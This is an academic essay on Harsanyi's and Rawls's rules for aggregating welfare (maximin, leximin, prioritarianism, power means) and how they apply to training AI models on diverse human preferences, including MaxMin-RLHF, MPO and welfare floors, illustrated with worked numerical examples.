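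Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin makes people choose as if they were certain to end up worst off. That is a strong assumption in the example, where the chance of being one of the nine is 9 per cent. Someone who maximises expected value would prefer C to B only if that chance were above about 41 per cent, with the other two groups kept in the same proportion to each other.

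But the equal chances are an assumption too. If people behind the veil have no basis for estimating probabilities, they have no more reason to think the positions equally likely than to assign any other probabilities. Harsanyi defended the assumption with the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any possibility. He added in a note that the assumption can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. This second defence is easier to maintain, but it bases the equal weights on ethics rather than on what a rational person would believe.

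The result also depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles. On his scale, someone who values an outcome at 4 is indifferent between getting it for certain and an even chance of outcomes valued at 1 and 7. These numbers already include any dislike of risk, so the chooser has no reason to be cautious a second time. If the numbers instead measure how well people's lives go, a cautious chooser can reasonably give extra weight to the low ones. Suppose the chooser replaces each value x with −1/x, which makes a fall from 2 to 1 ten times as bad as a fall from 5 to 4. B still wins narrowly, with an average of −0.24 against −0.25 for C. With −1/x², C wins, with −0.06 against −0.12 for B. Choosing C therefore takes a lot of caution, but far less than maximin, which is the limit as caution becomes infinite.

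The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a different way of being cautious, which Weithman (2025) discusses in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*. Buchak's chooser starts from the worst outcome and gives each possible improvement on it less weight than its probability. For example, an improvement with probability p might get a weight of only p². B's worst value is 1, with a 91 per cent chance of at least 4 more and a 40 per cent chance of another 4 on top of that, so B scores 1 + 0.83 × 4 + 0.16 × 4, or about 4.95. C scores 4.01. Applied to a society, this rule gives the worse-off extra weight, but not all the weight.

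Even a perfect theory of rational choice wouldn't settle which veil to use. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that people often mistake the disagreement for a technical one about decision theory. Rawls's veil represents autonomy and reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. This seems right, because if I choose B for a 40 per cent chance of a 9, I weigh my own possible gains against my own possible losses, whereas when the group adopts B, some people gain and others lose.

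### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument for adding up utilities doesn't use a veil of ignorance. His 1955 aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects if everyone in it is. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

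The proof starts from the last premise, which implies that the social value of a prospect can depend only on the list of individual utilities it gives. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the coin toss is the average of their utilities for the two outcomes, and the toss's social value must be the average of the two social values. The formula that turns individual utilities into social value must therefore preserve averages, and only weighted sums, with or without an added constant, do that. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Making them equal requires impartiality and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

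Maximin breaks one of the premises. For example, Ann and Bob can each take 4 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each on average. If society applies maximin to the final outcomes, it forbids the toss because someone will end up with 1, and so overrides a preference that Ann and Bob share. If society applies maximin to their prospects instead, it allows the toss, but however the coin lands, it will rank the result below the certain option it passed up.

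A defender of maximin can question the premise about society's preferences, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967, though he wasn't defending maximin. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally good claims to a medicine that only one of them can have. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. Another objection, which Amartya Sen raised in 1976, is that utilities defined by choices between gambles don't necessarily measure how well off people are. If they don't, adding them up isn't the same as adding up welfare.

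These premises matter to AI training because researchers rely on Harsanyi's theorem. Aouad and colleagues cite it to justify making average utility across the population the target of their reward model.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi's 1975 article is best known for its examples against maximin. In one, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, maximin forbids the Chicago job however small the risk, and by the same reasoning it would forbid crossing a street. Harsanyi concludes that the rule makes behaviour depend entirely on unlikely disasters.

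This refutes maximin as a general rule for decisions, but Rawls never proposed it as one. The traveller can estimate the chance of a crash and cares a lot about having a better job, so the case fails two of Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Harsanyi knew about these conditions and replied that maximin leads to sensible choices only when maximising expected utility would lead to nearly the same ones.

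His other examples concern distribution:

- **The antibiotic.** Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough medicine for one. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle gives the medicine to the cancer patient.
- **The mathematician.** A society can use its spare resources to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for it, or to give a severely disabled person training that would bring only a trivial improvement. The difference principle requires the training.
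- **The expensive treatment.** A treatment would very slightly help one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive some of the most brilliant people of higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment, however many people lose their education.

Harsanyi's antibiotic example is weaker than it looks because he identifies the worst-off patient before anyone gets the medicine, whereas maximin compares how the worst-off person fares under each choice. Whoever goes without the medicine dies now. If we count only the life each patient has left, the worst-off person gets none either way, so maximin is indifferent. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the treated patient's outcome under each choice, which is either a normal life or a few months, and so favors treating the healthier patient.

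The other two examples do work against maximin, because the disabled person is worst off whichever choice society makes. Rawls could answer that his principle concerns basic institutions and income, not education budgets for particular people. He also warned that counterexamples may only show that a theory is wrong somewhere, as every theory is. Harsanyi replied that this excuses only mistakes of detail, and that his examples concern the theory's central principle. The answer about scope protects Rawls reasonably well, but not anyone who uses maximin to settle individual decisions.

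Rawls had also appealed to Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. He thought sacrificing the worse-off for a larger total would do this. Harsanyi found the argument forced, because declining to give somebody a resource they had no prior right to isn't the same as using them. If it were, ignoring the student's great need for a trivial benefit to someone else would also treat the student as a means.

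### Hammond's condition and leximin

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond showed that a strong priority for the worst-off follows from a condition about two people. Suppose a choice between two options affects only Ann and Bob, Ann is worse off than Bob under both options, and they prefer different options. Hammond's equity condition says that Bob's preferred option must not rank above Ann's, no matter how much each of them stands to gain or lose.

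Many people would accept this for a single pair, at least when the amounts are similar. But applying it repeatedly can justify making many people worse off to help a few. We start with option B, which gives 91 people 5 or 9 and the other nine 1. We lower one of the 91 to 4 and raise one of the nine slightly, keeping that person below 4. The person who gains is still worse off than the person who loses, so Hammond's condition says that the change makes things no worse. After 91 such steps, 91 people have 4 and the other nine have somewhat more than 1. Raising those nine to 5 then helps them and hurts nobody. The result is C, so C must be better than B, even though we never asked whether the gains outweighed the losses.

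Hammond proved that leximin is the only rule that meets his condition, versions of Arrow's conditions, equal treatment of all individuals, and a stronger form of unanimity. The stronger form requires that an option rank higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Plain maximin fails this requirement. If the worst-off person has 1 either way, maximin ranks giving the other person 5 and giving them 9 equally, whereas leximin ranks 9 higher. Harsanyi notes that Rawls preferred leximin when the simple difference principle produced a tie.

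Leximin can also rule out a reform that would help the person who is currently worst off. Suppose Ann has 50 and Bob has 52, and a reform would give Ann 80 and Bob 49. Leximin rules it out because the lowest value would fall from 50 to 49. Ann misses out on a gain of 30 so that Bob avoids a loss of 3, even though she starts with less.

### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Maximin and the utilitarian rule require different kinds of interpersonal comparisons. To apply maximin, we need to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. To apply the utilitarian rule, we need to compare one person's gain with another's loss, regardless of who was better off to begin with.

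In the hundred-person example, replacing every value x with −1/x² moves the largest average from B to C, as the earlier calculation showed. It leaves C as the maximin choice because it keeps everyone's values in the same order. Adding 5 to each of the nine people's original values for all three options has the opposite effect. This changes our view of how well off the nine are, but not how they compare the options. Every total rises by 45, so B still has the largest sum. But the nine are no longer the worst off under B. The lowest value under B is now 5, against 4 under C and 1 under A, so the maximin choice moves from C to B.

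Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that the comparisons that can be made between people nearly determine the rule. If gains and losses are comparable between people but levels are not, then equal treatment, independence and the stronger form of unanimity leave only the utilitarian rule. If only levels are comparable, and we also require that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, the same conditions leave only leximin and its mirror image, which gives priority to the best-off. Adding even a weak preference for equality leaves only leximin.

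RLHF doesn't provide either kind of comparison by itself. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists among RLHF's inherited assumptions that all preferences can be quantified and measured. Some economists doubt this even for one person. The difficulty is worse for maximin, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. A developer who fits a separate reward model to each group can add any constant to a group's scores without changing any predictions, and so can make any group look worst off. The preference data don't supply a common zero point, so the developer has to choose one, for example by measuring each group's loss from a shared starting answer. Asking people directly how badly off they are would help, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

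### When numbers stop counting

Suppose one person has 1 point and a million others have 100 each. A reform would raise the one to 1.01 and reduce the others to 2. Under maximin, the reform is an improvement because the worst-off person gains and everyone else stays above them. The million would lose 98 million points in total, while the one would gain a hundredth of a point. The reform would still be an improvement under maximin if a billion people took the same loss.

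Rawls thought that such cases wouldn't arise under just institutions. He compared broad social groups, not individuals, and he expected policies that help the poorest group to help most of the groups above it as well. This may be a fair description of tax policy in a competitive economy. But his defence of the principle depends on facts about economies that may not hold when a developer chooses between two ways for a chatbot to answer.

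Another reply is that nobody suffers the loss of 98 million. Each person loses 98, and adding up losses across separate lives may be a mistake. The philosopher John Taurek held a view of this kind. *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (Bradley, 2009) describes Taurek's best-known case, in which a rescuer can save either two strangers or one. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the three an equal chance of survival. Most philosophers disagree, but even if Taurek is right, his view doesn't lead to maximin. If we compare the claims one at a time, each of the million has 98 to lose, while the worst-off person has 0.01 to gain. The worst-off person wins that comparison only if being worse off always matters more than having more at stake, which is Hammond's condition, and the critic rejects it.

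A more promising response is prioritarianism, which gives the worse-off extra weight but not absolute priority. For example, if we add up the square roots of the values, a gain of 1 counts for more the less somebody has. In the hundred-person example, B scores 243, C 202 and A 178, so B still wins, but by a smaller proportion than before. In the case of the million, the reform fails by an enormous margin. The drawback is that somebody has to choose how much extra weight to give. Maximin sets the weight as high as it can go, which is also a choice, and one that is hard to justify.

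### From basic institutions to AI systems

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, brought the veil of ignorance into the debate about AI. He argues that people hold different but reasonable moral views, so designing AI around a single theory would impose it on everyone else, even if the theory were true. Developers should instead look for principles people could accept as fair. One way to find them is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or how the technology would affect them.

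Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would value human control and oppose large gaps between the people who benefit from AI and those who lose out. A strong version of this last idea requires AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Applied globally, no AI system would count as aligned until it benefits the world's poorest people. Gabriel presents this as one possibility, and he expects people to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial product and a public service. He doesn't argue for using maximin to combine labelers' judgments of answers.

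Whether the difference principle covers AI depends on what counts as part of a society's basic institutions, or "basic structure". In later work, Gabriel argues that the principle applies when AI systems become part of this structure, and that developers must then pay particular attention to the effects on the worst-off. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a disagreement over whether private companies belong to the basic structure. Some philosophers include only institutions with legal powers of coercion, which would exclude AI developers. Others include any institution that affects people's lives deeply enough. On either view, the case for including a system that decides who receives welfare benefits is much stronger than the case for including one that suggests recipes.

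Even if the principle applies, it applies to institutions as a whole, and following it in each separate decision can defeat its purpose. Suppose a system makes two decisions that affect Ann and Bob. In the first, it can give Ann 1 and Bob 10, or give them 2 each. In the second, it can give Ann 10 and Bob 1, or give them 2 each. Maximin chooses equal shares both times, and each ends up with 4. If the system had chosen the unequal option both times, each would have had 11. A chatbot answers millions of questions, and the people worst served by one answer are often well served by the next, so this problem could be common, though it doesn't arise if the same people lose every time.

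The philosopher Derek Leben proposed maximin for individual decisions. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), he considers a self-driving car that cannot avoid putting somebody at risk. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would agree to from the original position. Leben, following Rawls, takes this to be the maximin choice. In *Ethics for Robots*, he extends the approach to other machines, such as search and rescue drones. He sees morality as a solution to the problem of cooperation between self-interested individuals, and he wants engineers to work on that problem directly instead of imitating human moral psychology.

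Suppose that swerving would give a car's one passenger a 20 per cent chance of survival and leave five pedestrians certain to survive, while braking would give all six people a 25 per cent chance. Maximin favours braking because the lowest chance of survival is then 25 per cent rather than 20. On average, 1.5 people would survive if the car braked, compared with 5.2 if it swerved. Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's use of maximin for such collisions. Rawls's own conditions for maximin also count against it, because the car has estimates of the probabilities and a person behind the veil of ignorance, who might be any of the six, would care very much about a chance of survival above the minimum. With an equal chance of being each person, they would have an 87 per cent chance of survival if the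 car swerved and a 25 per cent chance if it braked.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) take a less direct approach. They criticise two popular targets for alignment, human intentions and the ideal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, as incomplete. In their view, neither gives enough guidance when an AI system affects several parties, or enough weight to the need to justify the system's behaviour to those people, who may have very different values. Gabriel and Keeling think AI should follow whatever principles a fair process produces, and that these can vary with context. On this account, maximin is one principle that such a process might produce, and the best argument for it in a given setting would be that people there had fairly agreed to it.

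Maximin and the utilitarian rule both aggregate people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, because a preference doesn't record the reasons behind it and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. In the case of the chatbot that stopped mentioning Pell Grants, maximin would restore the information because poor students lose the most without it. The role-based view would restore it because a competent adviser tells students about money they are entitled to, no matter how many other users find it irrelevant. This seems the better explanation of what went wrong, and it doesn't require measuring the students' welfare. But people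 may disagree about what a role requires, for instance whether an assistant should volunteer moral advice. If negotiation fails, they again have to choose an aggregation rule to settle the disagreement.

### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off, and Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested these predictions in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus of up to £1.50. The four had fields of different quality, assigned at random, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the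 best fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. About half the participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest did not.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described in words and charts | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Played as a real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
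| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The odds ratio compares participants behind the veil with those who knew their field. A ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into a 72 to 28 split. The first study's figure is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies give a better idea of the effect.

After the harvest, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some now stood to gain by switching principles. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. Of those who had chosen to maximise the harvest from behind the veil, only 29 per cent repeated their choice when it was against their interest, compared with 33 per cent of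 those who had known their field.

Because fields were assigned at random, participants behind the veil had the equal chances that Harsanyi assumed. Anyone who cared only about their own expected bonus should have chosen the largest harvest, yet most chose to help the disadvantaged. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to fairness more than to caution. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether participants mentioned fairness in their written explanations explained 51 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of fairness, because participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and those who had just helped the disadvantaged were likely to call their choice fair. But an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), which Weidinger and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. People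 behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves.

The experiments are weaker evidence for maximin. Participants had only two principles to choose from, and neither was a compromise. When Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and colleagues offered one in earlier laboratory studies of income distribution, they found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and maximising beyond it. Participants in the harvesting game also never had to accept a huge loss to many people for a tiny gain to one. The wording seems to have mattered as well, since the effect disappeared when the principles had neutral labels. "Players who are most disadvantaged" may sound more deserving than "as many trees as possible".

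Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that the veil also made people favour the greater good in dilemmas where helping more people meant harming or neglecting fewer. This may not conflict with the harvesting results. If one person dies under one option and five die under the other, the worst-off person fares equally badly either way, and leximin also favours saving the five. The two principles lead to different choices only when people would end up at different levels, as they did in the harvesting game.

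None of this shows that the principle people choose is correct. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence cannot settle a normative question. Rawls's argument is about people who don't know their own characters or convictions, whereas real participants know both, and the only thing they don't know at first is their field. Gabriel points out that people in the past widely accepted serious injustices, and people today may be making similar mistakes.

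But the results do bear on justification in a more limited way. Gabriel wants principles that people continue to endorse once they have seen them in practice, and Rawls also thought that a conception of justice had to be stable. The participants who stood by their choice when it cost them a £1.50 bonus are evidence of that kind of stability, though losing £1.50 is a mild test. A developer who adopted maximin because most participants preferred it would be relying on majority rule rather than concern for the worst-off, and the participants who wanted the largest harvest would have been outvoted.

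## Training a model for its worst-served group, and milder objectives

A developer can use maximin as the training objective. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known way to do this, as a remedy for how ordinary RLHF treats minorities. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons predicts an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. The paper proved that the resulting language model must fall short of the best model for a given group. The minimum shortfall is larger if the group's preferences are more unusual or its share of the labelers is smaller.

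Their method first finds the groups and then trains for whichever is worst served:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each labeler to the reward model that makes all of that labeler's choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own labelers, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Estimate the average score that each group's reward model gives to the language model's current answers.
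5. Train the language model briefly on the reward model with the lowest average, with the usual drift penalty, and return to step 4.

In the hundred-person example, this procedure would favour a mixture of answers over the maximin choice, C. Always answering C gives the three groups 4, 4 and 5. Without a drift penalty, a language model can do better for the worst-served group by answering C 80 per cent of the time, B 11 per cent and A 9 per cent, which gives each group an average of 4.29. No other mixture gives the worst-served group a higher average. Because step 4 also averages over prompts, a group that loses on one question can make up for it on another, which avoids some of the waste of applying maximin to every decision separately.

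### The original tests

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Eighty per cent of the simulated labelers wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. RLHF with one reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so the model could satisfy both groups. The test therefore doesn't show what maximin does when helping one group hurts another.

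For the second test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play 60 labelers from two groups with different tastes. After four rounds, the clustering had put every labeler in the right group. These are the results on one of three datasets:

| Training | Reward model right about group 1 | Reward model right about group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
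|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, groups 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The win rates are against the original Tulu2 model, as judged by GPT-4. At a 10 to 1 ratio of majority to minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance, because it had learned the majority's preferences and the minority often disagreed with them.

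The 10 to 1 row makes maximin look better than it should, because its reward models seem to have been trained on an even mix of labelers. Compared with a single reward model trained on an even mix, maximin gained 1.5 percentage points for the first group and 8 for the second. On the other two datasets, its gains over the even mix ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 points. On those two datasets, recruiting equal numbers of labelers from each group achieved roughly three-quarters of the minority's improvement without any change to the algorithm. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

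### Groups, scales and noise

The developer must choose how many groups the clustering looks for, and this choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the developer chooses two for the hundred people. The nine whom maximin was supposed to protect are then averaged into a larger group, and maximin now favours B. The lowest group average is 4.4 under B and 4 under C if the nine join the 51, or 5 under B and 4 under C if they join the 40.

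Knowing the groups in advance solves only part of the problem. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that the developer knows which party each comparison came from. They also take as given how much weight each party deserves and whether its preferences are acceptable. Both are political decisions. A hostile group could gain a great deal from maximin if the developer recognised it as a party.

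Next, the developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale. As Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out, if one reward model gives every answer a lower score than the others do, maximin trains almost entirely on that model. Since comparisons don't fix a zero point for any group, such a gap may mean nothing. Researchers have therefore adjusted the scores in various ways before taking the minimum. In the hundred-person example, common adjustments give different results:

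| Adjustment to each group's values | Lowest under A | Lowest under B | Lowest under C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | C |
| Subtract the group's lowest value | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Subtract the group's highest value | −8 | −4 | −5 | B |
| Subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.2 | B |

The second row is a tie because every option is somebody's last choice. Each of these adjustments reflects a different view of what it means to be badly off.

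Maximin is also sensitive to errors. Suppose the reward model for the nine people wrongly gives C a value of 0.9 instead of 5. C then has the lowest minimum of the three options, so it drops from first to last. The same mistake lowers C's total from 409 to 372, which doesn't change the order of the totals. Small groups usually supply the fewest comparisons, so the reward model that maximin relies on most may well be the least accurate.

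Zhong and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that all parties care about the same few qualities and differ only in how they weigh them. Comparisons from large parties then help identify those qualities, so a small party's data is needed only to estimate its weights. They also choose the model that does best under the least favourable reward estimates consistent with the data. This sensibly guards against relying on an estimate that is too high by chance. Combined with maximin, however, it could direct training towards the party whose preferences the developer has measured least accurately, because that party's least favourable estimate will tend to be the lowest.

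### Minimising regret

A group's regret is the gap between the best it could have had and what it gets. Minimax regret chooses the option under which the largest regret is smallest. In the table above, subtracting each group's highest value from its scores gives its regrets with a minus sign. Minimax regret chooses B, under which the nine people lose 4 compared with their favourite, whereas under C the 40 would lose 5. If lotteries are allowed, choosing B 56 per cent of the time and C 44 per cent reduces the largest expected regret to 2.2.

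Regret doesn't depend on a group's zero point, because adding a constant to all of a group's values leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Choosing by regret still requires gains and losses to be comparable between groups, and it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose there is a fourth option that the nine value at 7 and everyone else at 0. It wouldn't be chosen, but it raises the nine people's regret to 6 under B and 2 under C. The choice therefore moves to C, where the largest regret is still 5, so a group could benefit from having an extravagant option on the list.

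The theorem in *MaxMin-RLHF* is about regret, meaning how far a model falls short of the best one for each group, but the algorithm raises the lowest score. Wang and colleagues' method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), combines the two. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts from each group's scores the best result that any model could achieve for that group after the drift penalty is deducted. The adjusted score then measures how far the model falls short for that group, so maximising the lowest adjusted score minimises the largest regret.

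MPO also avoids another round of reinforcement learning. It starts with a separate model for each group or objective, raises each model's probability for an answer to a power that reflects the model's weight, and multiplies the results. For example, suppose one model gives answers X, Y and Z probabilities of 80, 1 and 19 per cent, and another gives them 1, 80 and 19 per cent. With equal weights, the combined model gives Z 52 per cent of the time, because X and Y each have a very low probability in one of the models. Averaging the probabilities would give Z only 19 per cent.

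Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen 2.5-7B, using three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) in place of groups of people. They measured each model's win rate against the original model on each objective, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, and looked at the lowest of the three rates.

| Method | Lowest win rate, weak drift penalty | Lowest win rate, strong drift penalty |
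|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of the three models | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF did worse on its own criterion than an equal mixture of three specialised models. With the weak penalty, the mixture also had a higher win rate on each of the three objectives. A plausible explanation is that raising the lowest score from the publicly available reward models used in training did not raise the lowest win rate. The comparison comes from MPO's designers, and the differences under the weak penalty are small.

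### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

A developer who wants to help the worst-off must first find out whether anyone is badly off. Halpern and colleagues imagine one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but maximin and Nash welfare favour the first answer. If each labeler compares the two answers only once, however, the vote splits 50–50, just as it would if both answers were worth 2 to everybody.

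A second comparison by each person can tell these two populations apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person in the indifferent population who judges the same pair twice gives the same answer half the time. In the divided population, each person picks their favourite 73 per cent of the time, so their two answers match 61 per cent of the time. If people choose without noise, repeating a question is useless, but a second question about a different pair can still reveal which preferences go together. Labelers could instead pick the best of three answers, and the time they take to decide may also indicate how much they care.

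The developer has to record which labels came from the same person, because shuffling them destroys the pattern. In a related result, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about who gave each label, no method that minimises an average loss over the comparisons can reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary, even with unlimited data. Standard reward-model training is one such method.

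Clustering has the same requirement. If every labeler were indifferent between X and Y and made only one comparison, the second step of *MaxMin-RLHF* would assign those who happened to pick X to one reward model and those who happened to pick Y to the other. The refitted models would then describe two groups with opposite tastes, even though no such groups exist.

Even if we knew exactly how strongly each person prefers one answer to another, we couldn't tell from that who is worse off. The theories that recover a whole population from two comparisons assume where the zero point is.

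### Between the sum and the minimum

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the minimum. The power mean of n people's values u₁ to uₙ is

M<sub>p</sub> = ((u₁<sup>p</sup> + u₂<sup>p</sup> + … + uₙ<sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, so maximising it is the utilitarian rule. As p falls, low values count for more. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks options by Nash welfare, and as p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. In the hundred-person example:

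| p | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 6.24 | 4.09 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 5.47 | 4.08 |
| −1 | 4.23 | 4.07 |
| −2 | 2.94 | 4.07 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 1 | 4 |

B stays ahead until p falls to about −1.1.

Unlike the sum, Nash welfare ranks the options the same way when a person's values are all multiplied by the same positive number. Dividing the 40 people's values by ten gave A the largest sum, but it lowers every option's Nash welfare by the same proportion, so B still wins. Nash welfare does need a zero point for each person, and the choice of zero point can change the winner. If we decide that the nine people's value of 1 for B means no benefit, and subtract 1 from all their values, B's product becomes zero and C wins.

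Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's rewards to keep them positive. They acknowledge that this can change which model has the highest welfare. For example, adding 2 to everybody's values moves the choice at p = −2 from C back to B. Because the constant cancels out of every comparison, preference data can't show which choice is right.

It also matters whether the formula counts people or groups. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight. With equal weights for the three groups in the example, Nash welfare is 4.3 for C and 3.6 for B, so C wins. The group of nine people then has as much influence as the group of 51. This may be reasonable for three nations negotiating a treaty, but it is harder to justify for three clusters that an algorithm found in a set of labels.

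Bakker and colleagues used this family of rules in 2022 in the forerunner of the Habermas Machine. Changing one parameter let them favour statements with the highest average predicted approval or those that did most for the least satisfied participant.

### Soft maximin and adaptive weights

A related formula removes the dependence on a shared constant. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a rule that Chanwoo Park and colleagues proposed in 2024:

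S<sub>α</sub> = (1/α) × ln((e<sup>αr₁</sup> + e<sup>αr₂</sup> + … + e<sup>αrₙ</sup>) / n)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards. At α = 0 the rule is defined as the average, and when α is very negative it is close to the minimum. Adding the same constant to every reward adds that constant to the result, so the options keep their order. In the hundred-person example, B wins at α = −0.5 by 4.59 to 4.07, and C wins at α = −1 by 4.06 to 3.31.

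Developers can also apply such a soft maximin to several objectives for one answer. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 4.9 for harmlessness, and another scores 5 on both. Strict maximin ranks the second answer higher because its lowest score is 0.1 higher. With α = −1, soft maximin gives the first answer 5.58 and the second 5, so the large gain in helpfulness outweighs the tiny loss in harmlessness. This seems sensible for most pairs of objectives, though a developer might want a firm limit on harmful content instead. The moral case for putting the worst-off first doesn't carry over to objectives, because a low score for humour gives nobody the kind of complaint that a neglected minority has.

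Srewa and colleagues replaced the single α with weights that change during training. In their federated setting, each group keeps its preference data private and sends back only scores for the model's answers. The method keeps a running average of each group's scores and gives more weight to groups with low averages. For example, groups with averages of 0.7 and 0.8 would get weights of 73 and 27 per cent. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, it switches to a plain average.

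They tested this on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. One task was to predict how people in different countries had answered survey questions, scored from 0 to 1 on how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched each country's. With adaptive weights, the largest model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached an average score of 0.848 and a lowest score of 0.834. Training on the minimum gave lower average and lowest scores in all three models. Across the experiments, adaptive weights improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with plain averaging.

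Training only on the minimum often ended with a lower minimum than using adaptive weights. This is a failure of the training procedure and not of maximin as a goal, since maximin judges a result by its minimum. Srewa and colleagues think it happens because each step discards information from the other groups' scores that the model could have learned from. There were exceptions. When the smallest model predicted the answers of American demographic groups, training on the minimum had the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the possible answers for those groups, training on the minimum had a slightly higher minimum, 0.294 against 0.285, but a much lower average. The scores came from a model's estimates of each group's opinions, and predicting survey answers is much simpler than holding a conversation.

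### Welfare floors

Another compromise is to guarantee everyone a minimum and maximise the total beyond it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published in August 2026, Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues develop this idea for AI training. In the hundred-person example, suppose every group must get an average value of at least 2. B gives the nine people only 1, so the best solution is to choose B 75 per cent of the time and C 25 per cent. Higher floors cost more:

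| Floor | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 624 |
| 2 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 570 |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 517 |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 463 |
| 4.29 | 9% | 11% | 80% | 429 |

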